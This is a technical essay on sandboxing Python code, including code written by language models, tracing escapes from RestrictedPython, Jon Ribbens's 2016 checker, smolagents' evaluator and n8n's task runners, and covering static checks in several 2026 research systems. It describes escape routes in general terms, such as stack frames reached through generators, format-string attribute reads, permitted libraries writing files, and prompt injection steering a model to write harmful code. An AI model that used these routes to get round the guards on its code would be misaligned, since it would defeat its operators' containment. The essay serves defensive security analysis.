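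In 2025, a type confusion bug in CPython let code get past RestrictedPython. The bug was in how CPython ran a newer form of error handling, which RestrictedPython had allowed since November 2022, so RestrictedPython itself wasn't missing a check. According to GitLab's *CVE-2025-22153* (2025), the maintainers thought the fix belonged in Python, and removed support for the feature in the meantime.

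Crashes are a warning sign of such errors. A segfault is a crash caused by an invalid use of memory, and PyPy's documentation says that with enough effort "an attacker can turn almost any segfault into a vulnerability". That may be a little strong, since some crashes give an attacker no control over what happens. CPython's source code includes a folder of tests for known bugs that crash the interpreter. According to its README, developers leave some of these bugs unfixed because they are "deemed too obscure to invest the effort".

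### New versions of Python

Suppose the developer in the six-object example finds the last route from object 1 to object 6 and closes it by cutting the edge from 4 to 5. If the next version of Python adds an edge from 2 to 5, the code can reach object 6 again, even though every cut is still in place.

For each new Python version, RestrictedPython's *Contributing* tells maintainers to read the list of changes, compare the grammar with the old one, and update their list of introspection attributes. The tool also sensibly rejects any new kind of syntax element until someone writes a rule for it.

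When the maintainers audited Python 3.15, they found two new features that still got past that default, both described in RestrictedPython's *Changes from Python 3.14 to Python 3.15*. Lazy imports, which put off loading a module until the program needs it, reuse the syntax element for ordinary imports, so the tool accepted them. But the interpreter carries them out through a different function from the one the guard replaces. A new way of unpacking values inside a list expression also reused old elements and skipped a guard. The maintainers now refuse both features. They also found that some attributes of asynchronous generators, including one that gives access to a frame, had been missing from their list all along.

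An audit can also miss something. RestrictedPython's *Changes* records that in 2021 the maintainers read the list of changes in Python 3.10 and found nothing that needed action. According to *Snake in the Sandbox* (2026), an account of a similar flaw in another product, certain error objects began to carry a reference to the object that caused the error in Python 3.10. The reference makes debugging easier, but it also gives code a new way to reach that object. RestrictedPython's maintainers fixed the resulting leak in September 2024, almost three years after the audit.

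New parts of the interpreter also bring new memory errors. CPython has an experimental just-in-time (JIT) compiler, which translates Python code into machine code while the code runs. *Introducing lafleur, a CPython JIT fuzzer* describes a program that tries to crash this compiler by feeding it altered code samples. The program had found four crashes after about two months of development.

### Two hundred checks

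An attacker needs only one faulty check to get round a guard. If a guard depends on 200 checks, each with an independent 99% chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. Raising that to 95% would require cutting the error rate to about one in 3,900 checks.

The 13% figure assumes that the checks are independent, which is probably false. A developer who misunderstands one feature may get ten related checks wrong, while a good general rule may get fifty right together. This clustering raises the chance of a perfect guard above 13%, up to 99% if all 200 checks are right or wrong together. The figures of 200 checks and 99% per check are also made up, but 200 is not excessive for a large language. By Oracle's count, over 1,000 of Java's methods needed permission checks. If 1,000 independent checks each had a 99% chance of being right, the chance that all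 of them were right would be about 1 in 23,000. Java's developers reviewed every change to those methods, so they presumably did much better than 99% per check.

In July 2026, RestrictedPython fixed a hole caused by a single incomplete check. The tool has to stop restricted code from giving its own arguments the names of guard functions. Python functions can declare arguments in several ways, and according to GCVE, the check covered three of them but missed a fourth. Restricted code could use the fourth to replace a guard with a value of its own.

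### What each cut costs

Cutting every edge that looks suspicious would also break harmless programs, because they use the same edges. For example, programs use text formatting to print an average to two decimal places, and error messages rely on frames to identify the line that failed. In the six-object example, cutting 1 → 4 closes two routes, but it also prevents any program from using object 4.

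Cannon's design would have barred restricted code from loading any module written in C, because C code can bypass protections at the Python level. Ten lines of Python that use a common table library to average a column of sales figures would fail at the import, since those libraries rely on C for speed. Cannon accepted that much existing code would not work. Hardy recalls that at Tymshare, every new restriction on opening files broke legitimate programs, every new permission created security problems in programs that had been secure, and the final rule had fourteen "and"s and "or"s.

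The developer can also leave the edge in place and put a proxy on it, an object that checks each request before passing it on. Cannon preferred this approach, which keeps more programs working. But the proxy is another possible deputy, because it holds a reference to what it protects and acts on requests from untrusted code.

In the 2016 exchange, Ribbens said he could "mathematically prove" that his list of 23 permitted items had no holes by removing every item from it. The smallest version he considered realistic allowed only single expressions, with no built-in functions. Stinner thought cutting Python down to a calculator was a waste of time. He said it would be easier to write a calculator from scratch, because its author would control every line and could limit the size of numbers.

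### Could the developers just fix the bugs?

RestrictedPython's maintainers have released a fix for every hole described here, as developers do for ordinary bugs, and each fix stops people who only copy published attacks. New holes would presumably become rare eventually if Python never changed. A participant in the 2006 thread *In defense of Capabilities* wanted to believe that developers could plug every hole, "but experience (rexec) proves otherwise".

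The main difficulty is that many of the edges are intended. Frames, types and format templates work as documented, and Python's *Security policy* says that documented functionality is not a vulnerability. The policy also excludes crashes that leave the attacker no better off. This makes sense for CPython. Ned Deily (2020), a core developer, quoted the security team's view that someone who can already run Python code can do "far worse things" than crash the interpreter. But a guard's author then relies on a property that CPython's developers have never promised to maintain. They may eventually fix a memory error, but they have no reason to treat it as urgent, and they won't remove frames.

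Patches also tend to close one route at a time. After the formatting hole of 2023, RestrictedPython needed further fixes in 2024 and September 2026 for leaks involving Python's text-formatting library. Stinner (2016) noticed that when Ribbens patched his own sandbox, he seemed to have blocked a misspelt name and left the correctly spelt one open.

The number of remaining holes depends a good deal on how much code must be correct for the restriction to hold. That amount is easy to underestimate because the list of names available to restricted code may be very short. Stinner pointed out to Ribbens that the text type alone, which nearly every program needs, was about 20,000 lines of C, and asked whether Ribbens had reviewed them all.

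*Systematically finding bugs in Python C extensions* describes how a programmer spent two weeks checking 44 add-on libraries, about 960,000 lines of code, with a set of AI agents. They reported roughly 575 bugs, of which an estimated 10 to 15% were false alarms. In one library, a second pass found four bugs that the first had missed, and a third pass found five more.

That is about 0.6 bugs per thousand lines. Most of them would be useless to an attacker, and CPython's core has probably had more scrutiny than the average add-on, so the rate doesn't apply directly to CPython. Even at a tenth of that rate, the 126,000 lines that Stinner counted in two of CPython's directories would contain seven or eight such bugs, and an attacker needs only one of the right kind. PyPy's developers cited the size of CPython's code as a reason for not building their sandbox around it. A program generates PyPy's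 C code, and if that program is correct, the C code should not crash, which leaves far fewer lines to trust.

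## Can checking a program's text before it runs do better?

A guard has to deal with every object that restricted code might reach. A static check reads the program's text before it runs, and can refuse a whole kind of operation without anyone tracing where it leads. Python code usually needs a dot and an attribute name to get from one object to another, so a checker that refuses every program containing a dot blocks most of these paths, including those nobody has found. It also refuses almost every useful program, so working checkers allow some dots, and their safety depends on which ones.

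### Three checks on ten lines

Here is the sales average again, written with Python's standard library only:

```python
import csv
import statistics
amounts = []
with open("sales.csv") as file:
    for row in csv.DictReader(file):
        cell = row["amount"]
        if cell != "":
            amounts.append(float(cell))
average = statistics.mean(amounts)
print(f"{average:.2f}")
```

An import filter is the simplest check. It parses the program's text into a syntax tree and compares the module names in the import statements with an allow-list. Here it finds `csv` and `statistics`, and the program passes if both are on the list. Lines 3 to 10 don't affect the result. Python programs can also load a module by calling a built-in function, so developers normally combine the filter with a ban on that function's name.

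A deny-list of names covers the rest of the program. The checker collects every name and attribute in the tree and refuses the program if any is on the list. Most such lists include `open`, so line 4 fails the check. The developer can take `open` off the list, but then the program may open any file. Here the checker could read the file's name because it is a fixed string, but a program can just as easily build the name while it runs.

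Using the tree avoids refusing some harmless programs. A plain text search for "open" would refuse a program that averages a column called "open orders", but in the tree "open orders" is a string, not a name. Avoiding the opposite mistake, accepting a dangerous program, is harder because the list contains only names, and code can often reach a dangerous object without writing its usual name.

With a syntax-tree allow-list, the checker looks at the kind of every element in the program and rejects any kind not on the list. The ten lines need imports, assignments, lists, a `with` block, a loop, a condition, a comparison, function calls, attribute access, indexing and a formatted string. Like RestrictedPython, the checker rejects new kinds of element by default. But a single kind can cover both harmless and dangerous code. Line 8 uses attribute access to add a number to a list, and an escape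 through a stack frame also uses attribute access. In practice, the allow-list therefore needs a list of names as well.

Some distinctions don't appear in a program's text. The research-agent framework *MuninAI* (2026) lets a model write a number into its code if the user supplied it, but not if the model copied it from a document. Its designers decided against banning fixed values outright, because "syntax cannot distinguish a parameter from a datum". The number 0.2 looks the same in code whether the user typed it as a tax rate or the model found it in a report.

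Jon Ribbens's 2016 checker and the checks in three research systems from 2026 would all have rejected the harmless ten lines because they use `open`, and most would have rejected them for other reasons too. The host (the trusted program that runs the checked code) can work around the ban on `open` by opening the sales file itself and passing in only the rows. The checked program then needs no access to files, so nobody has to write a rule about which files it may open.

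### What an allowed module brings with it

Importing a module for the first time runs its top-level code, so *MuninAI* has its sandbox active from the first import. The top-level code usually begins with imports of its own, each of which stores a reference in the module's namespace. Any code that has access to the module can read those references as attributes.

A program that may import `statistics` can also reach `math`, even if `math` isn't on the allow-list, because `statistics` imports it. `math` is harmless, but other standard library modules import modules that open files or start programs, so allowing one of them can give a program access to something the list excludes. To find out what a list of twenty modules permits, a developer has to follow the references from all twenty, and do so again for each version of Python, because a module's maintainers can add an import without changing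 anything its users would notice.

Ribbens tried two measures that can reduce the problem. His checker refused suspicious attribute names, and the host gave the program a copy of the module with its inner modules removed.

### The challenge of April 2016

On 8 April 2016, Ribbens asked Python's developers to break a checker that he thought used a new idea. In Python, a name that begins with an underscore is private only by what he called a "gentleman's agreement". His checker enforced this by refusing any program that used such a name or attribute. Most of the attributes that expose the interpreter's internals begin with underscores, so this blocked a large share of the known escape routes. He also banned the `with` statement and two generator attributes without a leading underscore, withheld ten built-in functions and allowed no imports. He wanted to know whether the approach was "basically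 sound" or "fundamentally unworkable".

The first break came after 63 minutes, one minute longer than safelite had lasted. Arthur Darcet noticed that `exec`, which Ribbens had left available, gives code a full set of built-ins when run with a new namespace that has none. Ribbens then stopped restricted code from choosing a namespace. Less than half an hour later, Marcin Kościelnicki reached the host's stack frames through a coroutine, a kind of function that can pause. The attribute he used had no leading underscore and was new in Python 3.5, which Ribbens had never used.

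Stinner told Ribbens not to waste his time on yet another sandbox inside CPython. He said the idea was not new, since RestrictedPython also analysed the syntax tree, and that the design mixed allow-lists and deny-lists much as his own pysandbox had. Ribbens replied that he was doing the opposite of what Stinner had done, by starting small and adding things. Another participant, Nikolaus Rath, pointed out that Ribbens had just added two names to a list of forbidden attributes. Ribbens thought this missed the point, since no allow-list could cover every variable name a program might use.

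Ribbens also denied that the breaks showed much about his method. He called the first "just a stupid bug" and said the second relied on a feature he had not known about. Rath answered that new versions of Python might then keep breaking the checker. Ribbens accepted this, but said it was true of any sandbox that isn't built into its language. He is probably right, but his point supports building restrictions into a language more than adding them to Python.

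In the four days after the first two holes were found, nobody on the mailing list broke the core of Ribbens's design, the version without imports. He concluded that with almost no built-ins and a ban on names with leading underscores and a few others, the answer to his question appeared to be yes. But four days of volunteers' spare time is weak evidence. Maciej Fijalkowski told him that a secure design has to withstand people who spend more than five minutes on it and who are not on the list.

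Imports went much worse. Ribbens had left them out because restricted code might alter a module that the host also used. He added them on 10 April, after one participant said that blocking even the mathematics module was over-zealous. He allowed 24 modules and gave restricted code partial copies of them. Chris Angelico found that the copying broke several modules, including the fractions module, which no longer provided fractions. He also found that the decimal module gave restricted code the same settings object the host used, so the code could change how the host did decimal arithmetic. Ribbens removed that module.

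On 12 April, Stinner wrote a file through another of the allowed modules. He had expected to find a hole in the interpreter's C code, but the flaw was simpler. The checker had inspected the restricted program and replaced the built-in function for reading attributes in that program's namespace. It had not done the same for the library, whose code still used the ordinary function and would read a forbidden attribute for the program. This was another confused deputy problem, and inspecting the submitted text alone would not have revealed it, because the faulty step was in the library.

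Ribbens called the attack "pretty clever" and cut his list of modules. Within 47 minutes of Stinner's message, Angelico counted four modules left and expected at least one more to go. Ribbens wrote that he regretted adding imports at all, because they had distracted from his original question.

Angelico said the approach works if a developer needs only a calculator, because the checker can refuse all attribute access and accept nothing but numbers and operators. "That's pretty useful, and safe," he wrote. Such a program holds only numbers and has no way to reach other objects from them, though it can still tie up the processor by computing an enormous power. Ribbens wanted to allow at least variables, attributes and function calls as well. Angelico warned that "every bit of additional power brings with it additional risk". He had once tried to let outsiders control parts of a server, and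 had found it impossible to allow the control he wanted without also allowing control he didn't want.

Ribbens warned people on the project's front page not to use his checker for any purpose in the real world.

### RestrictedPython: check, rewrite, then guard

A checker that only reads the program's text has to accept or reject `row["amount"]` on line 6 without knowing what `row` will be when the program runs. RestrictedPython rejects what it can recognise as dangerous from the text, and rewrites much of the rest so that a guard function can check the operation at run time, when the object exists.

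As RestrictedPython's documentation describes it, the process goes roughly like this:

1. The host passes the program's text to a function that replaces Python's own `compile`.
2. The function parses the text and applies a policy, which has a rule for each kind of syntax. The rule can accept the element, refuse the program or rewrite the element.
3. Where a rule rewrites something, a call to a guard function takes its place. On line 9, `statistics.mean` becomes a call that hands the guard the module and the text "mean".
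4. The function compiles the altered tree to bytecode, and the host runs it in a namespace that contains the guards and a reduced set of built-ins.

The host supplies the guards. OSV's *CVE-2026-55830* lists the four most important, which cover reading attributes, reading items, writing and printing. A website could use them to let a visitor's script read a page's title but not its author's account details. This is far more flexible than a ban on dots. It also means RestrictedPython is only partly a static check, and its safety depends on guards its own developers may never see.

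According to RestrictedPython's documentation, compiling a program this way is not enough for a sandbox, because the program can still call libraries unless the host restricts them too. The introduction to version 8.1 states that RestrictedPython "is not a sandbox system or a secured environment", but that it helps to define a trusted environment and run untrusted code inside it.

During the 2016 challenge, Ribbens said that nobody considered RestrictedPython a failure. Stinner thought this was because nobody had seriously audited it. The four CVEs the tool received between 2023 and 2025 suggest that Stinner was right. Ubuntu's security notice *USN-7355-1* (2025) covers all four.

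| CVE | Date | What the restricted code could use | Possible effect, according to Ubuntu | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2023-37271 | July 2023 | Stack frames, reached through generators | Running arbitrary code | Versions 5.3 and 6.1 |
| CVE-2023-41039 | 30 August 2023 | String formatting, which reads attributes named in a template | Leak of sensitive information | Versions 5.4 and 6.2 |
| CVE-2024-47532 | 30 September 2024 | An attribute on an error object, and the `string` module | Leak of sensitive information | Version 7.3 |
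| CVE-2025-22153 | 23 January 2025 | A type confusion in CPython's own error handling | Running arbitrary code | Version 8.0, which removed support for the feature |

The stack-frame flaw was a gap in the checks on attribute names. In principle, a more careful list would have prevented it.

The formatting flaw is a harder problem for a method based on syntax, because a format template names the attribute inside a string. The syntax tree therefore showed no attribute access for RestrictedPython to rewrite. Exploit Intel's *CVE-2023-41039* (2023) rates the flaw's severity at 8.3 out of 10 and lists no workaround. One of the three ready-made sets of built-ins that RestrictedPython offers to hosts includes the `string` module, which provides another way to format text. That module was also involved in the 2024 flaw.

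The 2025 flaw was in CPython, not in the checker's rules. According to Debian's record, it affected CPython from version 3.11 until 3.13.2. A program that passed the checker could therefore escape on one release of CPython but not on the next. At best, checking a program's text can establish what the program would do on a correct interpreter.

CVEs also undercount the problems. RestrictedPython's changelog for August 2024 mentions a fix for a potential breakout in one of the project's guard functions but lists no CVE for it. Two more CVEs followed in 2026, one for the incomplete check on argument names and the other for string formatting again, bringing the total to six in a little over three years.

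Some Debian users still get RestrictedPython without the fixes. Debian's *Information on source package restrictedpython* shows that Bookworm, an older release of the operating system, provides a beta of version 4.0 with five of the six flaws open. The two flaws from 2026 are also open in the newer Trixie release.

### What Rice's theorem rules out, and what it doesn't

During the 2016 challenge, Isaac Morland kept asking Ribbens for a formal proof that his checker was secure. Ribbens replied that almost no software has such a proof, including the software that runs the internet. He also asked whether his critics had turned off JavaScript in their browsers, since they could not prove that its sandbox was secure. This is a fair reply to the demand for proof, but it gives little reason to trust his checker, because browser makers have put far more work into their sandboxes than he had put into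 his.

Any checker also faces a mathematical limit. In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice proved that no procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has a given behaviour, unless all programs have that behaviour or none do.

A short argument shows why. Suppose someone had a perfect checker for the question "Does this program ever delete a file?" Take any program that only does arithmetic, and add a last line that deletes a file. The longer program deletes the file exactly when the arithmetic comes to an end. The perfect checker could therefore tell us, for every arithmetic program, whether it ever finishes. Alan Turing had proved in 1936 that no procedure can do this. (Strictly, both results assume a computer with unlimited memory. A real computer has a limited number of possible states, but far too many for a checker to go through.)

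Programs that never finish are also a practical problem. In the 2016 thread, Oscar Benjamin posted two lines of code that use only ordinary list operations and allocate memory endlessly. When Jonathan Goble ran them, his Windows computer froze so completely that he had to hold down the power button. Ribbens had already said his checker couldn't prevent this kind of problem.

Rice's theorem rules out a checker that is right about every program, but it doesn't make static checks hopeless. A checker can still be sound, meaning that it never passes a harmful program, if it may also refuse harmless ones. A checker that refuses everything is sound but useless, while Angelico's calculator is sound with respect to files and networks and would be useful to some people. The theorem doesn't settle how much of Python a sound checker could accept.

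Mathematical undecidability also doesn't explain why the Python checkers failed. People escaped from Ribbens's design and from RestrictedPython by using an attribute missing from a list, or a library function that the check did not cover. A checker can determine whether a program contains the name `open`. It is harder to show that programs without forbidden names cannot do forbidden things, because that requires an exact account of what every permitted construct does.

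Morland asked whether anyone had written such an account for Python as a formal semantics. Angelico thought the official documentation more or less qualified, but that proving the sandbox unbreakable would still be virtually impossible. The documentation is written in ordinary English, which is not formal enough for a proof. Even a correct proof would not have ruled out the type confusion of 2025, because that bug was in the interpreter and the proof would have covered only the language.

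### How research systems used such checks in 2026

Several systems published in 2026 still use similar checks when they run Python written by a language model, though their developers expect different things from the checks.

SeqMaestro searches DNA and RNA sequences for features that predict some biological outcome, and a model proposes many of those features as short Python functions. The model's prompts contain rows of the user's data, so a malicious data file could lead it to write harmful code, which would be a prompt injection. Saveliev, Kacprzyk and colleagues (2026), in *SeqMaestro*, describe three safeguards:

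- The checker accepts imports only from a short list, refuses `open` and four other built-in functions, and refuses attributes that begin and end with a double underscore. At the top level, a file may contain only imports and function definitions.
- The code runs with few built-ins and a restricted way of importing.
- The system compiles the same syntax tree that it checked. It never parses the text a second time, so no difference can arise between the code it checked and the code it runs.

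They say these safeguards "make accidental or casual misuse difficult", and that stopping a determined adversary requires an isolated process. That seems about right given the record of similar designs.

SeqMaestro also handles refusals sensibly. If a function passes the checks but fails on the data, the system returns it to the model once, with a description of the failure. If the safeguards reject a function, the system discards it and counts the rejection, so the model learns less about what the checker lets through.

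DrugClaw answers questions about medicines by querying several dozen databases. For each query, a model writes a short program. *DrugClaw and DrugAudit* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a checker that refuses nine kinds of syntax in these programs, including `while` loops, classes and `with` blocks. The checker allows only four modules, for JSON, mathematics, text patterns and statistics. The ten-line average would fail because it uses `csv`, `with` and `open`. According to the paper, code within these limits might still reach the host through Python's objects, so a proxy around each database tool blocks the attributes that would make this possible. The proxy is itself a guard inside the interpreter, so it has the same weaknesses as other such guards.

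DrugClaw's checker rejected fewer than 1% of the programs in the reported runs. When it rejects one, the system calls the database tool's ordinary search function with the original query instead. A refusal therefore does little harm, and a developer with such a fallback can set strict rules. A general coding assistant usually has no such fallback, so each refusal leaves a task undone.

*MoMHa* (Mukherjee and Tanjim, 2026) relies more on deny-lists. To improve the Python code that builds a model's prompts and reads its answers, a coding agent rewrites it about a hundred times per subject area. Before each version runs, a checker looks for banned modules, attributes, and functions such as `open`. The system also sets time limits and gives the code almost no environment variables. For mathematics, Mukherjee and Tanjim lift the ban on `eval`, which runs text as a Python expression, because programs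 that parse formulas need it. The checker can see the call to `eval`, but it can't inspect an expression that the program builds while running.

The paper reports a code-safety score, the average over six checks, for programs from its own system and from an earlier one that had no checker. On the seven subjects where an agent wrote the code, the earlier system scored 0.62 and the new one scored 1.00. The difference is weak evidence that the new system's programs are less dangerous. The new system always scores 1.00 because its checker rejects any program that would score less. The earlier system scored zero on two subjects because its code was malformed and would not have run. Without those two subjects, its average is about 0.87, and part of the remaining gap comes from programs that lacked a required class.

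Mukherjee and Tanjim also state that the programs they plan to release have passed the checker and "cannot perform filesystem or network operations". A deny-list can't support a claim that strong, because it shows only that the programs don't use the listed names. That may well be enough for code from an agent that was trying to raise a score and had no obvious reason to hide anything, but it wouldn't be enough for code that someone wrote to get past the list.

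Developers also have to decide what happens when the check fails. In *OpenAI4S* (2026), a system for scientific work, the default check refuses code with clear signs of an attack and lets everything else run. Users can have a language model judge the doubtful cases. If the model's verdict is unreadable, the system treats the code as unsafe, but if the model is missing or the call to it fails, the code runs. This keeps work going during an outage, but it also lets an attacker who can cause an outage run doubtful code without the model reviewing it.

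Rejection rates aren't enough to judge how good any of these checks are. DrugClaw reports that its checker rejected fewer than 1% of programs, so it wrongly rejected fewer than 1%. This suggests that strict rules need not make models useless, at least when the programs are short and the task is narrow. But the rate would be the same if every harmful program had passed. MoMHa's figure is even less informative, because the roughly 30% of versions that got through had to pass four hurdles, only one of which was the checker. To measure how often the checkers miss harmful programs, researchers would have to test them on programs known to be harmful, including some written by people who had read the rules and were trying to get round them.

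## What happened when the same designs were given to code-writing models?

SeqMaestro, DrugClaw and MoMHa each run short programs for one narrow task. General-purpose products have to run far more varied code, for users their developers don't know. Two such products, smolagents and n8n, show how similar guards fared. Smolagents is Hugging Face's library for code agents. n8n is a tool for linking web services into automatic workflows, and users can add their own steps in Python or JavaScript.

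### An evaluator in place of the interpreter

rexec, safelite and pysandbox all let CPython run the restricted code and tried to limit what that code could reach. Hugging Face's developers instead wrote an evaluator of their own, LocalPythonExecutor, which is itself a Python program. As Hugging Face describes it, the evaluator parses the model's code into a syntax tree and then carries out the operations in the tree one at a time, under three main rules:

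- The code may import only modules on an allow-list. Williams (2025), in *Autonomous AI Agents*, gives the default list, which has 11 modules, including those for mathematics, statistics, dates and text patterns. Developers can add others.
- Any operation that the evaluator's authors have not defined raises an error.
- The evaluator counts operations and stops a `while` loop after a million rounds. Later versions also stop the whole program after 30 seconds by default.

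The ten-line sales average would fail on its first line, because `csv` is not on the default list. If the developer fixes that and the program reaches line 9, the evaluator looks up `statistics`, finds `mean` and calls it. CPython then runs `mean` like any other library function, and the evaluator has no control until `mean` returns.

This is about half of the new Python implementation that Josiah Carlson had in mind after pysandbox failed. The evaluator is new, but it works with CPython's own objects and libraries, which are in the same process as the application.

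In the spring of 2025 the developers added another check. According to Hugging Face, the evaluator now inspects every value an operation returns and rejects dangerous modules and functions. This check looks for the forbidden object itself, however the code reached it, whereas earlier guards tried to block each route to the object.

That is a real improvement, but it still depends on a list of what is dangerous. It also checks only what a call returns, so a library function can delete a file before the check happens, and may return nothing to check. The announcement warned that local execution is "NEVER 100% safe".

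### Two fixes and a third report

The first CVE for an escape from the evaluator was for a flaw in version 1.14.0 that let attackers use permitted modules and functions to run any code on the host, according to NVD's *CVE-2025-5120 Detail*, published on 27 July 2025. Hugging Face fixed this in version 1.17.0. The developers already knew about this type of hole, since the tutorial for version 1.13.0 warned that harmless-looking packages can give access to harmful ones, and showed the evaluator blocking an example.

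The second CVE, from September 2025, involved special attributes, which expose much of Python's internals and have names that begin and end with a double underscore. OSV lists every version before 1.21.0 as affected. Version 1.21.0 blocked calls to special methods, but Hugging Face added that the executor was still "not fully isolated" and that untrusted code should run in a remote one.

Almost seven months later, NVD's *CVE-2026-4963 Detail* recorded that this fix was incomplete. Python can call special methods in several ways, and the check covered only some of them. The rule against undefined operations didn't help, because the developers had defined these operations but missed a side effect of how Python carries them out. RestrictedPython's incomplete check on argument names was a similar mistake.

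According to NVD, an exploit was already public, and Hugging Face did not respond when told about the flaw. Snyk's *smolagents@1.26.0*, the security company's page on the late May 2026 release, lists no fixed version for an escape that affects every release since 1.21.0 and appears to be the same flaw.

### When the allowed library can do the damage

Code can do harm without escaping if the developer has allowed a library that can be used harmfully. Hugging Face gives the example of an image library, which a program could use to fill the disk with thousands of pictures.

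In July 2025, Ben Williams, a researcher at the security firm NCC Group, tested an allow-list from Hugging Face's course on agents, which more than 100,000 people had signed up for. One of the course's examples adds six libraries to the list, including pandas, which handles tables, and NumPy, which handles arrays of numbers. Williams asked a model to read source files from the disk and create a new file, using only the data libraries. This worked, though not every time. An attacker who could do the same might overwrite the agent's own program, and would then not need to defeat the evaluator.

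The test used small models, and Williams wrote the requests directly. It therefore shows that a model could write such code, but not how often an attacker could get it to do so through a web page or a spreadsheet cell.

The libraries worked as intended. People use pandas to read tables from files, and a developer who wants the average of a sales column has good reason to allow it. An import filter can allow or block pandas, but it can't restrict pandas to one file. Williams recommends leaving the default list unchanged and writing a specific, limited tool for each outside service the agent needs.

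NVD's *CVE-2026-2654 Detail* describes a similar problem with networks. If the developer has allowed a library for web requests, the code can use it to reach addresses inside the company's network that outsiders normally can't reach. Whether this is a flaw in the evaluator is debatable, since the developer allowed web requests, but Snyk lists it as a vulnerability in every version.

### What Hugging Face told its users

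Whether an escape counts as a vulnerability depends partly on what the makers promised, and Hugging Face's documents made different promises.

In an early, undated version of its tutorial, Hugging Face described the evaluator as "designed for security" but "not watertight", and suggested remote execution to readers who wanted to be "extra cautious". By version 1.13.0, Hugging Face was telling readers that no local Python sandbox can really be watertight, and that the only secure way to run model-written code is to isolate it from their own environment.

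The library's reference page, which explains how each part works, took longer to change. In the edition for version 1.25.0, Hugging Face still wrote that restricted imports and built-in functions made the evaluator "suitable for running untrusted code". But Roucher (2026) warned in *smolagents 1.25.0*, the description published with the same release on 14 May, that the evaluator "can be bypassed and must not be used as a security boundary". By then the evaluator had three CVEs for escapes, the latest seven weeks old.

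Consistent with the warning, Hugging Face now writes on the reference page for version 1.26.0 that the evaluator "is not a security sandbox" and directs anyone with untrusted code to a remote executor. This is much better advice, but it makes future CVE counts harder to interpret. If the evaluator is not supposed to be a security boundary, Hugging Face can reasonably treat a new escape as expected behaviour, so a drop in CVEs after May 2026 would be weak evidence that the evaluator had become harder to escape.

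### Seven advisories for n8n

An n8n workflow might collect sales figures every morning, average them and post the result in a chat. Users build most of it from ready-made steps, but one step, the Code node, runs JavaScript or Python they write themselves. The n8n server stores passwords and keys for the services it connects to, so an attacker has much to gain by escaping that step.

The first of the recent Python advisories concerns a version of n8n's Code node that used Pyodide, which is CPython compiled to WebAssembly, a format for running code in a restricted environment. Any logged-in user who could edit a workflow could run commands on the host with n8n's own privileges. *CVE-2025-68668* (2025), a record from INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, rates the severity at 9.9 out of 10. One workaround was to switch to the task runner, n8n's newer way of running Python, which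 checks the syntax tree and uses an allow-list of modules.

Twenty-three days later, the task runner had its own CVE. According to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-0863* (2026), the escape used string formatting and error handling, features that had already caused trouble for RestrictedPython and pysandbox. By late June there were four more CVEs, described in GitLab's *CVE-2026-25115* (2026), NVD's *CVE-2026-27494 Detail*, OSV's *CVE-2026-42234* (2026) and INCIBE's *CVE-2026-49444* (2026).

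| CVE | Published | Fixed in | Missing guard, by kind | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-68668 | 26 December 2025 | 2.0.0 | Separation of Pyodide from the host | INCIBE |
| CVE-2026-0863 | 18 January 2026 | Releases after 1.123.14, 2.3.5 and 2.4.2 | Checks on string formatting and error handling | INCIBE |
| CVE-2026-25115 | 4 February 2026 | 2.4.8 | Not specified | GitLab |
| CVE-2026-27494 | 25 February 2026 | 1.123.22, 2.9.3 and 2.10.1 | Limits on some built-in objects | NVD |
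| CVE-2026-42234 | 4 May 2026 | 1.123.32, 2.17.4 and 2.18.1 | Not specified | OSV |
| CVE-2026-49444 | 23 June 2026 | 1.123.48, 2.21.8 and 2.22.4 | Input validation | INCIBE |

A seventh advisory, GitLab's *GHSA-jwm3-qcfw-c5pp* (2026), published on 16 June, has no CVE. It describes code that got past the syntax tree check and reached the namespace of the module running it. Including this one, the task runner had six advisories between 18 January and 23 June, about one a month.

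The problem also affected JavaScript. NVD's *CVE-2026-27495 Detail* describes an escape from n8n's JavaScript task runner. n8n fixed that escape in the same three releases as the Python escape of 25 February.

The attackers in these records are logged-in users with permission to edit workflows, not models. The flaws matter when several people share a server and shouldn't all have its passwords, but an escape gains nothing for a sole user who already runs the server. The flaws are also relevant to model-written code, because a model that could edit workflows would have the same opportunity as these users, and so would an outsider who controlled the model through prompt injection.

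Corgea's *n8n has a Python Task Runner Sandbox Escape Vulnerability* advises administrators who couldn't upgrade at once to let only fully trusted users edit workflows, or to turn Python off, as a temporary measure against the May flaw. Neither option relies on the guard.

### The same flaw with and without a container

n8n can start its task runners in two ways, called internal and external mode. In both, the n8n server passes a piece of code to a runner, which carries it out and sends back the result. The modes differ in where the runner is and whose rights it has.

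In internal mode, the n8n server starts the runner as a separate process with the same user ID. n8n's *Set up task runners* calls this "insecure by design". The two processes have separate memory, but that gives little protection because the shared user ID lets the runner open any file that n8n can. Code that gets past the guard could therefore read n8n's database, its encryption key, the stored passwords and the environment variables.

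In external mode, the runner has its own container next to n8n, often called a sidecar. A small program there starts the runner and passes it only the environment variables that the administrator has listed. Users write the same Python in the same step, and the guard has the same flaw. But code that gets past the guard is now in a container that holds neither n8n's database nor its encryption key.

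According to INCIBE, the January flaw could let an attacker take over the whole n8n instance in internal mode, but in external mode the attacker's code would run in the sidecar, "which significantly reduces the vulnerability impact". GitLab rates the 4 February flaw 9.9 out of 10 but considers a lower rating more appropriate for external mode.

This comparison is unusually clean because the flaw and the guard are the same in both modes and only the outer boundary differs. But it measures what an attacker could reach, not how many attacks occurred.

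According to NVD, an attacker inside the sidecar might still gain access to other tasks on the same runner or interfere with them. A runner can handle five Python tasks at once by default, according to n8n's *Task runners*. If a payroll workflow ran at the same time as the sales average, code that escaped from one might be able to read the other's data. n8n's *Harden task runners* recommends further limits on the container, including a read-only file system, an account with few rights and a rule against reading the environment variables of running processes.

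Internal mode was still the default in December 2026, so an administrator who never changes the setting gets the weaker mode. n8n has deprecated internal mode from version 3.0, and the server logs a warning when it starts that way.

The records for the May and June flaws could mislead that administrator. They mention only that an attacker could run code on the runner's container, but internal mode has no such container, and n8n warns that code that escapes in that mode has the same access as n8n itself. n8n's guides are also somewhat inconsistent. The hardening guide describes runs of the Code node as "secure" before recommending any extra measures, while the set-up guide calls the default mode insecure.

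### Who looked for the holes, and has anyone used them?

None of these records describes a model that found an escape by itself. The finders they name are all people or security companies that were looking for flaws. The records therefore show that skilled people can get past such guards, but not how often a model would do so during an ordinary task. Hugging Face reports that it used the evaluator for many purposes and never observed any damage. That is some evidence that the evaluator prevents damage from accidental mistakes, but Hugging Face made the evaluator and gives no figures.

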